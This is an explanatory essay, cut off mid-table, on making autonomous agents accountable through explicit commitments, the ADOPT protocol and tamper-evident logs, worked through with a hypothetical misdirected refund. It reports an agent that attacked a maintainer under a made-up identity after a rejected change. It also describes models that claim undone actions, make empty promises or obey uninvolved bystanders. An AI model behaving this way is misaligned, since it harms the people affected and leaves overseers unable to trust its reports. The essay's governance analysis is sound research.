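# Accountability by design: can auditable commitments and logged actions make autonomous software agents governable?

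## What accountability means when software acts for people

Accountability is a relation in which one party, the account-taker, can call on another, the account-giver, to explain its conduct, and can then judge that conduct. Ministers are accountable to parliament in this way, and doctors to their profession's disciplinary tribunals. Accountability by design is the attempt to build such relations into a system so that everyone concerned knows, before anything goes wrong, who must answer to whom, for what, and on what evidence. Students of government have written about accountability for decades, but *Accountable Software Systems*, a report by Könighofer, Kroll and colleagues on a 2023 seminar of computer scientists, lawyers and philosophers, still described it as an emerging area in software. It matters more now that companies hand work to agents, which are software that chooses and carries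 out actions on someone's behalf without approval of each step.

In a hypothetical case, a customer wants to return a $1,900 sofa to an online retailer. The retailer handles returns with a support agent it bought from a software company. The software company is the agent's developer, and the retailer is its deployer, the party that puts it to use. The retailer has instructed the agent not to issue refunds above $200 without an employee's approval. The support agent arranges a pick-up with a carrier, whose own agent schedules the van and reports when the driver has collected the sofa. After receiving this report, the support agent sends $1,900 to a different customer without an employee's approval. The customer who returned the sofa complains that she has not received her refund.

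Nobody knows yet why the money went astray. The carrier's agent may have passed on the wrong order number. The developer may have shipped an update that made the agent less likely to follow the instruction. Or the retailer may never have set the limit in its payment system, which left one sentence in the agent's instructions as the only safeguard.

### Three phases of giving an account

The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) traces it to Norman England, where William I required property holders to render a count of what they possessed and royal agents listed the results in the Domesday Books. Citizens now expect the authorities to account to them. Political accountability has older roots. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026), a survey of the concept for computer scientists, notes that elected officials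 in ancient Athens had to justify their conduct before a public assembly ten times a year and could face trial if they lost its confidence. An auditor checks figures against a clear standard, whereas an assembly decides whether an explanation is persuasive. The refund case calls for both kinds of account. An auditor could check a list of the agent's payments, but an explanation of why the agent made them would be judged more like an official's speech to the assembly.

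Bovens deliberately defines accountability narrowly. The account-giver has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct to a particular account-taker, who can ask questions and pass judgment, and the account-giver may face consequences. A press release does not qualify because it is addressed to nobody in particular and gives nobody a chance to question the issuer. The consequences need only be possible. Bovens avoids the word "sanctions" because some effective account-takers, such as ombudsmen in many countries, have no formal power to punish.

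Schillemans (2013), in *The Public Accountability Review*, divides accountability into three phases. In the information phase, the account-giver reports what it did. The retailer tells the customer that its agent paid the wrong person and produces the payment record. In the debating phase, the account-taker tests that report. The customer asks why nobody approved so large a refund, and the retailer must justify the omission or admit that it cannot. In the judgment phase, the account-taker reaches a conclusion and decides what should follow. This need not be punishment, and Cranefield and Oren list other remedies, taken from work on public services. The retailer could pay the right customer, compensate her for any bank charges, or put the $200 limit into the payment system so that the same mistake cannot recur.

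Scholars often complain, with some reason, that "accountability" means whatever its user wants. Cranefield and Oren cite a review of 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations that found 113 distinct conceptions. Schillemans found more agreement in 210 papers from 40 journals in six disciplines. Only about half of the papers defined the term, but roughly three quarters of those that did shared a common core: answering, after the event, to someone with a legitimate claim, for work done on others' behalf. Those papers make up 40 per cent of the total, so the agreement is only partial.

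Some of the remaining confusion arises because "accountability" has two meanings. Bovens, Schillemans and Goodin (2014), in *Public Accountability*, distinguish accountability as a virtue, a term of praise for those who behave well, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which one party can hold another to account. In the mechanism sense, a retailer has no accountability if its customers cannot demand an explanation, even if its agent never misdirects a refund. A retailer whose agent errs every week may still be highly accountable if customers can demand one.

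Only some parties are entitled to start the process. Chopra and Singh, in *Accountability as a Foundation for Requirements in Sociotechnical Systems*, borrow the legal idea of standing, in which the account-taker may complain because it had a legitimate expectation about how the other party would behave. Patients expect a hospital to keep their records private, so they can demand an explanation after a leak. Ownership also gives standing, as Bovens and colleagues note, so the retailer's shareholders can question its managers about the $1,900 even though it was the customer who lost the money. The customer will probably ask for her money back, while the shareholders will probably ask whether the approval rule works. The retailer, the developer and the carrier can each blame the others, which is known as the "problem of many hands" and which Helen Nissenbaum discussed for computing in 1996.

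### Responsibility, liability and other neighbours

People use "responsible" and "accountable" interchangeably, but there are two kinds of responsibility. Forward-looking responsibility is an obligation to see to a task. The retailer's payments manager has the job of approving refunds above $200, even when nothing goes wrong. Backward-looking responsibility connects someone with an event that has already happened. If the manager had switched off the approval alerts, the manager would be partly responsible for the misdirected refund.

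*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) follows the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart in distinguishing between being a cause of an event, having a role with tasks or duties, being legally liable, and being morally responsible. A cause need only be a necessary element in some set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. A wrong order number from the carrier's agent would count, as would the support agent's failure to check it. Software can therefore be a cause, and it can have tasks. Porter and colleagues do not hold it legally liable or morally responsible, because no legal system treats an AI system as a legal person, and because they think software cannot choose not to act as it does and so cannot have moral duties. Other philosophers reach the same conclusion for different reasons, such as software's lack of consciousness.

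A person can also be responsible for something without owing anyone an account of it. Cranefield and Oren repeat an example from the political scientist Melvin Dubnick, in which a bus passenger leaves the seat between two strangers empty, and the strangers meet and later marry. The passenger helped bring about the marriage but does not have to explain it to anyone.

Answerability is the duty to give reasons on demand. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), a philosophical paper, distinguishes it from blameworthiness. People who deploy agents owe an answer first, and blame becomes an issue only if they can neither justify nor excuse what happened. The retailer has to explain why it let software move money, and it may have a good reason. Cranefield and Oren summarise a classification by Jonathan Fox in which answerability with no prospect of consequences is a soft form of accountability.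 It becomes a hard form once someone can impose a penalty or order compensation.

Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to undergo punishment for it. If a court orders the retailer to pay the customer $1,900, the retailer must pay, however candid its explanation was.

Transparency means that information is available. A retailer that publishes its monthly rate of mistaken refunds is transparent, but that figure doesn't let the customer question the retailer about her own sofa. Bovens treats transparency as necessary for accountability but not sufficient, because information can be available without anyone in particular examining it.

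Traceability is the ability to tell from records who did what, when and under which authority. The refund is traceable if an investigator can establish that the support agent sent it at 14:02, on the retailer's authority, with no approval on file. *Outlining Traceability* (2021) extends the term to how a system worked, how people built it and for what purpose. In *From Traceability to Justifiability*, a study of the records that software-delivery platforms keep, Azarang (2026) places traceability between provenance and justifiability. Provenance is where something came from, such as which version of the developer's software the retailer was running. Justifiability is whether the evidence available at the time permitted the step. Of the three, only justifiability provides a basis for rejecting a step. For the refund, this would mean checking for a valid approval before the money left. A system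 is auditable when its records are enough for an outsider to reconstruct its conduct and judge it.

The $200 limit is a form of control. Bovens points out that accountability is one way of exercising control, but orders and financial incentives are not accountability because they direct conduct without anyone having to explain anything. Accountability begins when the customer asks why the agent did not keep to the limit.

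### Agents among people and other agents

The retailer, its customers and the carrier form a sociotechnical system, which consists of people and organisations interacting through shared technology and is studied together with the rules that bind them. Chopra and Singh call these people and organisations principals. Agents act on behalf of principals, who can owe duties or be owed them. In their scheme, the retailer, not the support agent, owes the customer whatever the agent was supposed to do.

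Computer scientists also study multiagent systems, in which several agents interact, sometimes under the control of different organisations. The support agent and the carrier's agent form a small one. Cranefield and Oren ask what such agents would need in order to give and demand accounts themselves, and imagine a team of robots working under a human operator in an earthquake zone. When a delivery robot arrives hours late, the operator asks why it left the direct route and learns that a rescue robot was in the way. The operator then asks why it did not request a new aerial map before it met an uncharted hazard. A rule allowed such requests only when the existing map was at least a day old, and this one was two hours old. The operator shortens the period to one hour. The team gets a better rule without anyone being punished, though the scenario assumes that every robot answers truthfully.

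It is more doubtful whether software can complete the judgment phase. Cranefield and Oren expect a rational agent to put more effort into goals for which it might face sanctions. But Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, argue in effect that nobody can sue or imprison an AI system, or make it feel remorse. A designer can program an agent to avoid penalties, but a penalty that falls only on the support agent gives the customer nothing, so she still needs a principal to answer for the agent's actions.

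Older customer service automation raised few of these difficulties. A conventional refund program follows rules written by a programmer, and it would send a $1,900 request to a manager's queue every time. The newer agents run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and work from a goal. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) describes such an agent as breaking an objective in ordinary language into steps, calling on outside tools to carry them out, and adjusting its plan to the results. The retailer's instructions no longer describe what its software did, so someone has to find that out separately.

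These agents also delegate limited authority to one another. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) warns that when agents trigger one another's behaviour, responsibility spreads across owners, users and system designers until no one can cleanly attribute it. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) accepts that no single agent may be fully responsible for a joint outcome, but offers a more hopeful view. It cites the precedent of company law, which can hold a firm liable as a whole without first dividing the harm among its employees. That precedent fits the support agent fairly well, since one retailer runs it, but it fits less well once the carrier's agent is involved, because no single firm runs both.

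An agent can issue a refund in seconds while it deals with other customers, so no employee can watch every step of every conversation. According to *Binding Agent ID*, the retailer must either have people confirm each step, which reduces the agent to a tool, or let the agent run and accept the risk of abuse.

Nguyen and colleagues examine a real incident in which an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source agent system, proposed a change to a shared software project. The maintainer, who looks after the project's code, rejected the change, and the agent then attacked the maintainer. The agent used a made-up human identity, and its operator could not be identified. The maintainer had a good deal of evidence, but there was no one to answer for what the agent had done.

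People who want to make agents governable disagree about what accountability should rest on. Chopra and Singh start from explicit commitments, which are software-readable statements of who owes what to whom, and under which conditions. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) gives priority to records, because people need a trace of an agent's whole run to reconstruct failures that build up over many steps. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) argues that the law needs a reliable path from each action to an identified person or organisation, because even complete observation of an anonymous actor doesn't provide a defendant. Nguyen and colleagues argue that some arrangements of people, software and institutions leave nobody able to answer for what happens, however hard the people involved try. Others put prevention first, and would have the payment system refuse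 the $1,900. *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) recounts that computer security traditionally relied on prevention, until Weitzner and colleagues proposed making data leaks easy to trace and leaving punishment to the law.

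## The view that accountability is built from explicit commitments

One group of computer scientists holds that accountability consists of promises and a few related duties, all written in a form that software can read. The customer who returned the sofa, for example, can complain because the retailer promised her a refund. Munindar Singh set out the core idea in 1999 in *An Ontology for Commitments in Multiagent Systems*, and Chopra and Singh later extended it into a general scheme of who is accountable to whom. At the University of Turin, Matteo Baldoni, Cristina Baroglio, Roberto Micalizio and Stefano Tedeschi turned it into a procedure that agents follow when they take on work.

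Singh (1999) argues that a commitment should be judged by what happens in the world, not by any agent's mental state. This matters when agents come from different companies. For example, a retailer cannot inspect a carrier's agent to learn what it intended, but it can find out whether a driver collected a sofa.

### The life of a commitment

A commitment has four parts. In C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent), the debtor promises the creditor to bring about the consequent if the antecedent comes true. Suppose the retailer allows itself five days to pay refunds. Its promise to the customer is then:

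`C(Retailer, Customer, driver collects sofa, Customer receives $1,900 within five days)`

Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith (2019), in *A Coupled Operational Semantics for Goals and Commitments*, describe the states a commitment passes through. When the retailer accepts the return, it creates the commitment, which is *conditional* because nobody has collected the sofa yet. When the driver takes the sofa away, the commitment becomes *detached*, meaning the condition holds and the retailer now owes the money outright. It becomes *satisfied* if the customer receives $1,900 in time and *violated* if the five days run out first.

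After the mistaken payment at 14:02, the commitment stays detached, because the customer doesn't have her money and the retailer still has time to pay her. If an employee spots the error on the third day and pays the right customer, the retailer keeps its promise, although it is $1,900 out of pocket. The retailer violates the commitment only if the fifth day ends and she hasn't been paid. Telang and colleagues treat a deadline as part of the statement that has to come true. "The package has arrived by 11am" is false at 10am but can still become true. If the package is still missing at 11am, the statement is permanently false. A program can run a test this definite, and the customer doesn't have to show that anyone was careless.

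The commitment can also end in other ways. It *expires* if the antecedent can no longer come true, for instance because the customer missed the last date for returns. The customer can *release* the retailer, perhaps because she would rather have a replacement sofa. The retailer can cancel before the driver comes, but cancelling afterwards counts as a violation.

Only the debtor can create a commitment, so the retailer cannot make promises on the carrier's behalf. A commitment also doesn't imply a promise in return. In an example from Telang and colleagues, a merchant who commits to providing a coffee for $9 does not commit anyone to buying it. Penalties are part of the organisation in which the parties deal with each other, not part of the commitment. For example, an online marketplace might close the account of a buyer who wins an auction and doesn't pay.

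A debtor can delegate a commitment to another party, which takes its place. The retailer might hand its refunds to a payment company, for example. Singh (2019) adds, in the lecture slides *Service-Oriented Computing*, that the original debtor remains ultimately responsible. Under that rule, the retailer could not escape the customer's complaint by putting more companies and agents between itself and her.

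Two parties may disagree about the state of a commitment because they have seen different messages. When the driver takes the sofa, the customer knows at once that the retailer owes her money, but the retailer doesn't know until the carrier's agent reports. In *Tosca*, King, Günay and colleagues (2017) describe a similar case in which a buyer pays an escrow service, which holds the money for the seller. The buyer now expects delivery within a fixed time, but the seller doesn't know that this period has started. Their method works out which extra messages a set of commitments needs to keep both sides informed. In this case, the buyer forwards notice of the payment to the seller.

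In the refund case, the customer would send the retailer her collection receipt. The retailer would then have two reports of the same event, which would not match if the carrier's agent had passed on the wrong order number. Somebody would still have to compare them. King and colleagues' method gives the parties enough messages to reach compatible conclusions, but it does not check whether the messages are true.

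### Five kinds of requirement

The parties to a refund owe one another more than the payments they have promised. Chopra and Singh begin with expectations. For example, a group that meets regularly may expect the last person out of the room to switch off the lights. Once the organisation recognises that expectation as legitimate, it becomes an accountability requirement, and whoever leaves last must answer for lights left on. There are five kinds of accountability requirement, each with an account-giver, an account-taker, an antecedent and a consequent.

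| Requirement | Who answers to whom | For what | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical commitment | The party that makes a promise answers to the party that receives it | Bringing about the result | The retailer answers to the customer for the $1,900 |
| Dialectical commitment | The party that makes a claim answers to the party that receives it | The truth of the claim | The carrier answers to the retailer for its report that a driver collected the sofa |
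| Authorisation | The party that gives permission answers to the party that receives it | Making the permission usable | The customer, having agreed to a collection, answers to the carrier if nobody opens the door |
| Prohibition | The party under the ban answers to the party that imposed it | Not doing what the ban covers | The payments manager answers to the retailer for switching off the approval alerts |
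| Power | The party that grants the power answers to the party that receives it | Making sure that using the power has an effect | The retailer answers to the payments manager if the payment system ignores the manager's approval |

An authorisation concerns an ordinary act, such as entering a building. A power concerns an act that changes what people owe one another, such as cancelling an order or approving a refund. A radiologist, for instance, might empower a junior colleague to issue diagnoses after routine examinations but not in cases of suspected tumours. In both cases, the party that grants the authorisation or power is accountable for it. If the guard at the gate has never heard of a visitor's permission to enter, the permission is worthless, and the visitor has good reason to complain to whoever issued it.

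Chopra and Singh distinguish a prohibition from the mere absence of an authorisation. Software can enforce an authorisation by refusing access to anyone who lacks it. In their scheme, only sanctions can enforce a prohibition, because they want principals to remain able to break rules for good reason.

It is harder to place the $200 limit. It looks like a prohibition on the support agent, but in this scheme only principals can owe anything. Chopra and Singh, in *The Thing Itself Speaks*, an earlier and longer version of their argument, apply the same rule to software that schedules meetings. The retailer's instruction to its agent therefore creates no accountability at all. Some person or company has to accept the limit, for example:

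`Prohibition(Developer, Retailer, no approval on file, agent refunds more than $200)`

If the developer signed a contract with that term, it was in breach at 14:02, three or four days before the retailer could break its promise to the customer. If the payments manager had agreed to build the limit into the payment system, they would have to explain why it wasn't there. If neither had accepted anything, nobody had committed to anyone to enforce the retailer's rule. The notation does not show which of these is true, but writing the limit down in it requires a name in the first position. The retailer could therefore have discovered that it had no name to put there before the agent handled its first refund. This is probably the most practical benefit of the approach.

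The customer has no stake in the limit in any of these versions. She is entitled to complain about her missing refund, but whether anyone approved the other payment is between the retailer and whoever accepted the limit.

Claims need different treatment from promises, because people dispute facts. In *Combining Practical and Dialectical Commitments for Service Engagements*, Telang, Kalia and colleagues write a claim as D(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent) and give it two states at once, one for whether it is true and one for whether the debtor still maintains it. In their example, a customer tells the network-equipment company Cisco that goods arrived damaged, Cisco denies it, and a court finds that the goods were intact. The customer's claim is now violated but still asserted. When she accepts the finding and withdraws the claim, it becomes violated and terminated. Likewise, if the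 carrier's report about the sofa named the wrong order, it was false from the start, but the carrier could go on asserting it until somebody with authority decided the matter. Their notation therefore adds a place for the court or organisation to which the parties can turn.

Designers can combine the five kinds. Chopra and Singh (2018), in *Sociotechnical Systems and Ethics in the Large*, imagine rules for driverless cars under which a regulator prohibits owners from using a car without a roadworthiness certificate. The manufacturer commits to the regulator to install a device that safely disables a car after it has run for more than an hour without a certificate. The owner has the power to override the device by declaring an emergency. Similarly, the retailer's payment system could block large refunds, and a manager could lift the block but would then have to explain why.

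### A hospital with unclear duties

Chopra and Singh tried out their scheme on a published study by Abraham and Reddy of how an academic hospital moved patients between departments. The hospital had 501 beds and about 50,000 emergency visits a year. To transfer a patient from the Emergency department to the Neurosciences department, an Emergency physician would enter a transfer order and the Inpatient Access department would assign a bed. The charge nurses, who ran the departments' nursing shifts, would then arrange the handover.

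In practice the handovers often went badly, and Chopra and Singh extract ten problems from the study. The charge nurse in Neurosciences was often not ready to hear the report on an incoming patient. The patient then waited in Emergency for hours, and by the time of the report the Emergency nurse had forgotten some details. Nurses near the end of a shift did not report free beds, because doing so could mean an hour of cumbersome work. Emergency sometimes moved patients without involving Inpatient Access, so they arrived in Neurosciences unannounced. The records software did not alert nurses to new transfer orders, so they had to keep checking for them.

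Chopra and Singh answer with nine sets of requirements. Neurosciences authorises Emergency to upload its reports electronically, so nobody has to wait for a nurse to come to the telephone, and Emergency commits to uploading them in good time. Neurosciences commits to the hospital to report each bed as soon as it comes free. Both departments commit to telling Inpatient Access about every transfer. The records software has no commitments of its own; the company or team that runs it commits to the hospital to make it notify the departments of new orders.

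They object that the hospital's own workflow diagram shows only the order of the steps. If a physician orders a transfer and the patient never moves, nobody can tell from the diagram who should answer for it, or to whom. In their version, each duty has a debtor and a creditor. The patient is also a party to whom the hospital owes adequate care, whereas Abraham and Reddy had treated the patient as something the departments pass along.

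Chopra and Singh built their model from the published study and ran no trial, so there is no evidence that fewer patients would have waited. They say that the requirements would not necessarily prevent any of the ten problems, since no one can force autonomous parties to do what they owe. The duty to report free beds, for example, would give the hospital grounds to call Neurosciences to account for a hidden bed. But the hospital would first have to find out about the bed, and the nurse at the end of a shift would have as much reason to hide it as before. *The Thing Itself Speaks* concedes more generally that accountability for something the account-taker cannot observe is meaningless.

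The modelling also leaves much to judgement. Neurosciences complained that patients arrived from Emergency with incomplete laboratory work. In *The Thing Itself Speaks*, Emergency owes the receiving departments a complete report on each patient, and the hospital has a duty to those departments to monitor their workloads. In the later article, Emergency owes completed laboratory work to the patient, and the hospital empowers employees to refuse assignments beyond their capacity. Both versions have the same authors and model the same problem at the same hospital, but they give the right to complain to different parties.

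### How agents take on duties in ADOPT

The requirements in the hospital bind people and departments, and Chopra and Singh say less about how a software agent takes on a particular job. The Turin group addresses this with ADOPT ("accountability-driven organization programming technique"). Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues (2018) designed it after finding a fault in JaCaMo, a widely used platform for programming multiagent systems (MAS), and describe it in *Computational Accountability in MAS Organizations with ADOPT*.

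The JaCaMo platform assigns an organisation's goals to agents according to their roles. In Baldoni and colleagues' example, an agent called Giacomo is building a house and has hired another agent, a company, as the plumber. Giacomo then decides to add air conditioning and assigns the job to whoever holds the role of plumber. The platform automatically turns this into an obligation for the company, which has no plan for installing air conditioning, so the job fails. It is impossible to say who should answer for the failure, because the company could not have foreseen the request when it took the role, Giacomo broke no rule, and the platform has no information about what its agents can do.

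Baldoni and colleagues conclude that an organisation should negotiate goals with its agents instead of assigning them. They lay down five principles, which they consider necessary but not sufficient:

1. All the dealings for which agents may have to answer take place within a single organisation.
2. An agent can join the organisation only by playing a role that the organisation defines.
3. Before adopting a role, the agent must know all the powers that come with it.
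4. An agent is accountable only for goals that it has explicitly accepted.
5. An agent must have the chance to ask for the provisions it needs to reach a goal, and the organisation may accept or reject the request.

The protocol has two phases. In role adoption, the organisation invites an agent to play a role and tells it which powers the role carries. The agent refuses or offers itself, and the organisation accepts or rejects the offer. In goal agreement, the organisation proposes a goal, and the agent can refuse it, accept it, or accept it on condition that the organisation supplies provisions. These messages create five kinds of commitment.

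| | Who owes whom | If | Then |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Agent owes organisation | The organisation accepts the agent's offer to play a role | The agent takes on a C2 for every power of the role |
| C2 | Agent owes organisation | The agent has promised somebody to use one of its powers | The agent uses that power |
| C3 | Agent owes organisation | The organisation accepts the agent's provisions and requests the goal | The agent agrees to pursue the goal |
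| C4 | Organisation owes agent | The organisation has requested the goal and the agent has agreed | The organisation reports that the provisions are in place |
| C5 | Agent owes organisation | The organisation reports that the provisions are in place | The agent reports that it has achieved the goal |

With ADOPT added to JaCaMo, the plumbing company can decline the air conditioning job without penalty, or offer to do it if someone builds the walls first. Suppose Giacomo accepts that provision and makes a firm request. If the company then backs out, it violates C3. If it agrees but the walls are never built, Giacomo violates C4 and is accountable for the missing air conditioning. If Giacomo confirms that the walls are standing and the company still doesn't deliver, the company violates C5.

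C4 and C5 depend on reports, which is hard to reconcile with Singh, who insists on judging commitments by what happens in the world. An agent that falsely reports success satisfies C5 as written. A support agent operating under ADOPT could send $1,900 to the wrong customer, report that it had paid the refund, and have no violation on record until somebody checked the bank account. ADOPT also lets software agents be debtors. Baldoni and colleagues claim only that such agents can have some control over events, not that they have free will, and they hold that an agent without control is not accountable.

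Baldoni and colleagues also set out to verify the protocol using a temporal logic, a formal language for describing what can or must happen as a process unfolds. The main property is that whenever the protocol creates a commitment, there is at least one course of events in which the creditor releases it or the debtor satisfies it. They take this to establish principles 4 and 5, and regard principles 1 to 3 as built into the structure of roles and commitments. Another property is that once the organisation has accepted an agent, the agent always has the chance to take on the duties of a role. Their safety test uses the negation of the main property, so it adds nothing new.

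Baldoni and colleagues support these properties by pointing to diagrams of the messages. A model checker, a program that searches every possible course of events, could check the properties mechanically, but they leave out the details of that step. The properties concern only what is possible. If the reasoning is right, ADOPT itself never prevents an agent from keeping a promise. This doesn't show that agents do keep their promises, and the investigation of failures is outside the scope of their work.

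### Terms that nobody wrote down

ADOPT works only if agents ask for the right provisions, and an example from Baldoni and colleagues shows how difficult this can be. Carol hires Bob, a bricklayer, to spackle the walls of an old room, and Alice, a painter, to paint them white afterwards. Bob has an open tin of a new, dark spackle and uses it, since nobody has told him what colour it should be. The next day Alice finds dark walls, which will take twice as much paint as she expected.

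Alice promised Carol white walls at an agreed price, but she could hardly have foreseen that Bob would use dark spackle, since the great majority of bricklayers use white. Bob's choice caused the problem, but he had no reason to think the color would matter to anyone. Perhaps Carol should have checked that the two jobs were compatible. Baldoni and colleagues use the story to show how hard it is to determine accountability by computer, and they don't say which of the three should be held accountable.

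ADOPT would produce a definite verdict. Alice would probably have asked for one provision, that the walls have a coat of spackle before she starts. Carol supplies it, which satisfies C4 and detaches C5. If Alice now declines to paint the room, she violates C5 and is accountable. The protocol therefore holds her responsible for the condition she left out. Baldoni and colleagues accept this kind of result in general, because an agent that asks for too little has declared the goal possible. But it seems harsh on Alice. As they observe, people do not normally write down conditions that hardly ever change, and Alice would have asked for white spackle only if dark spackle had occurred to her.

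The same thing could happen with the sofa. Suppose the support agent agrees to pay the refund if the carrier reports a collection, and the carrier's agent reports one with the wrong order number. The carrier has met the condition as written, so the fault appears to lie with the retailer. The result would be different if the condition had required the report to include the order number of this return, which is the sort of term people add after the first mistake.

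Missing terms can also leave an account-taker with no grounds for complaint. In Chopra and Singh's example of driverless cars, the manufacturer might listen to passengers' conversations and use them to target advertising. If no rule mentions conversations, the manufacturer has broken no rule, even though the passengers have lost privacy. Chopra and Singh expect the parties to notice such outcomes and revise the rules. This is reasonable for a car that will be on the road for ten years, but it does little for passengers whose conversations were used before the revision.

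The Turin group's later work deals with what to do when something unexpected happens. In *Reimagining Robust Distributed Systems through Accountable MAS*, Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues (2021) have agents agree in advance on an account template, which states who may ask for an account, under what conditions, and what information the answer must contain. They programmed it for a simulated factory in which robots press metal plates. When the supplier reports a delay, one robot may ask another how many plates remain. It then runs at 70 per cent of normal speed if there are at least five, at 30 per cent if there are two to four, and stops if there are fewer than two.

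The retailer and the carrier could agree on a similar template that requires the carrier's agent to supply the order number, address and time of any collection on request. The retailer could then use these details to look into a customer's complaint. But here too, someone has to anticipate the question. A template for collections would not help if an update from the developer had caused the problem.

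### Commitments and agents built on language models

Singh, Chopra and the Turin group developed most of these ideas for agents that run on plans written by programmers. Such an agent commits to something by sending a message that its designers have defined as a commitment. A language model takes instructions in ordinary sentences and makes promises the same way, to anyone who talks to it. Cranefield and Oren still listed the formal modelling of accountability norms as open work in April 2026.

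Somebody has to write the commitments. Chopra and Singh expect the people concerned to work them out among themselves, perhaps with help from users' descriptions of what they need. Dam, Mahala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards autonomous normative multi-agent systems for Human-AI software engineering teams*, would give part of the job to the language model. They envisage teams in which a few people work with many programming agents. The initial rules would come from project policies, ethical frameworks and knowledge of the field, with developers correcting them, and the model would turn further instructions into commitments as they arose. In their example, a team leader tells a coding agent, "I'll review the pull request in the next 24 hours", a pull request being a proposed change to the code. The agent records this as:

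`C(TeamLead, CodingAgent, PR_Submitted, Review_Within_24h)`

The sentence and the formula do not quite match. The leader's 24 hours begin when the leader speaks, whereas in the formula they seem to begin when someone submits the pull request. The difference is harmless here, but a similar mismatch in a rule about money would not be. "Get approval for refunds above $200" might become a limit on each payment or on the total for each customer, and an agent that had recorded it as a limit on each payment could send one customer ten payments of $190 without approval. Dam and colleagues have built the core of their individual agents, but the rules, the commitments and the tests with developers are still plans.

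This approach also has some early industrial use. According to *Architecting Agentic Communities using Design Patterns* (2026), XMPRO Technologies governs groups of agents with "Rules of Engagement", which represent duties and permissions as tokens. Agents can formally delegate obligations to one another, but legal responsibility stays with the people and organisations they act for.

A language model may also make a promise it cannot keep. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, give the example of a chatbot that offers to remind a user of something tomorrow, although it will not run again until the user writes. A support agent makes a similar promise if it tells the customer that a colleague will call her back but has no way to alert one. This conflicts with the old rule that no agent can commit another. If Chopra and Singh are right that only principals can owe anything,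 the debtor is presumably the retailer, where nobody knows about the promise.

Tang and colleagues gave five models 293 requests for things such as reminders, call-backs and summaries to arrive the next morning. Nearly half came from voice-assistant commands and customer-support requests. The team wrote the rest from templates because records of real chatbot conversations contained almost no such requests. A response counted as a failure if the model made an impossible promise, claimed to have done something it had not done, or made a feasible promise without calling the tool needed to carry it out. With no tools and no information about what would happen after the conversation, four smaller models failed in 45.9 per cent of responses. GPT-6.1 Sol, a far stronger model, failed in 4.4 per cent, mainly because it declined requests or asked questions. Like the others, it sometimes made a promise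 without calling the necessary tool.

Tang and colleagues partly answer the question of whether software can check duties written in natural language. They use a language model to find the promise in an agent's text, then fixed rules to compare the promise with that agent's tools and settings. The checker's verdicts agreed with people's at 0.70, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and its errors were mostly false alarms. Having the agent rewrite flagged replies removed more failures than giving the model strict instructions, and led to fewer needless refusals.

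The checker looks for a call to the right kind of tool but does not compare the details of the call with the promise. If the support agent promised to refund the customer tomorrow but scheduled the payment to somebody else, the agent would still pass the check.

A language model must also correctly identify who can end a promise. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise*, tested six models in simulated workplace chats. For example, an assistant promises a member of staff that it will book a room once an agenda is final, and someone later tells it not to. Only the person who asked for the room, or someone authorised by that person or by company policy, is entitled to release the assistant from that promise.

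Without a written policy, the small model Qwen3.5-9B still booked the room in 69 per cent of runs after the person who requested it had cancelled. It typically acknowledged the cancellation, then booked the room a few turns later. The larger Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6.1 Sol made the opposite mistake, dropping the promise in 89 and 83 per cent of runs when an uninvolved colleague told them to. Five of the six models also revived a cancelled promise in at least two thirds of runs when a bystander told them to.

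A one-paragraph policy on who may cancel a commitment raised GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent, but smaller models continued to act on promises that no longer stood. A ledger in which the agent recorded its own commitments eliminated this error in four of the five models on which Wei and colleagues tried it. Adding the ledger to the policy raised GPT-6 Luna's accuracy from 49 to 83 per cent. These results support the commitment view, since the ledger contains much the same information as Singh's notation and the policy supplies the rule on release. The test covered small office tasks, though, and the agents had no reason to keep a misleading ledger.

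When agents pass work to one another, their commitments form a chain. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems*, attach to each handover a record of the result, the permissions, the budget and a criterion for completion. As in ADOPT, the receiving agent owes nothing until it accepts. The delegating agent must then monitor the work, check the result against the criterion and find a replacement if the other agent fails. Teams organised this way beat other arrangements by up to 18.7 points on task performance and by 10.2 points on a score for responsibility.

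Three of the four parts of the responsibility score, however, register a failure only when a tool or the surrounding software returns an explicit error. If an agent tells a payment system to send $1,900 to the wrong customer, the system sends the money and returns no error. The delegating agent would catch the mistake only if the completion criterion specified which customer should receive the money.

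## The view that accountability is built from records nobody can quietly change

The retailer and the carrier might disagree about which order number the carrier's agent sent. Each company keeps its own log and could edit it before showing it to anybody. A written commitment cannot settle the disagreement because it records what the carrier owed, not what its agent did.

Distributed systems, in which separate computers work together by exchanging messages, have had this problem for decades, especially where different organisations own the computers. In *PeerReview*, Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007) argue that organisations that do not trust one another can still hold one another to account if misconduct leaves proof that a third party can check. This proof comes from a tamper-evident log, a record of actions that lets others detect later alteration or deletion, and it also protects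 a company that did nothing wrong. The retailer can still edit a file on its own server, but it risks getting caught.

### Hashes, chains and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 32 bytes. The same text always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

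In a hash chain, the computer calculates each entry's hash from the entry itself and the hash of the entry before. Here are four entries from the retailer's log, with invented hashes shortened to four characters:

| Entry | Text | Previous hash | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13:58 Carrier's agent reports a collection | 0000 | 8c1f |
| 2 | 14:01 Support agent looks up the order | 8c1f | 27ae |
| 3 | 14:02 Support agent pays $1,900, approval: none | 27ae | e05b |
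| 4 | 14:03 Support agent closes the return | e05b | 91d4 |

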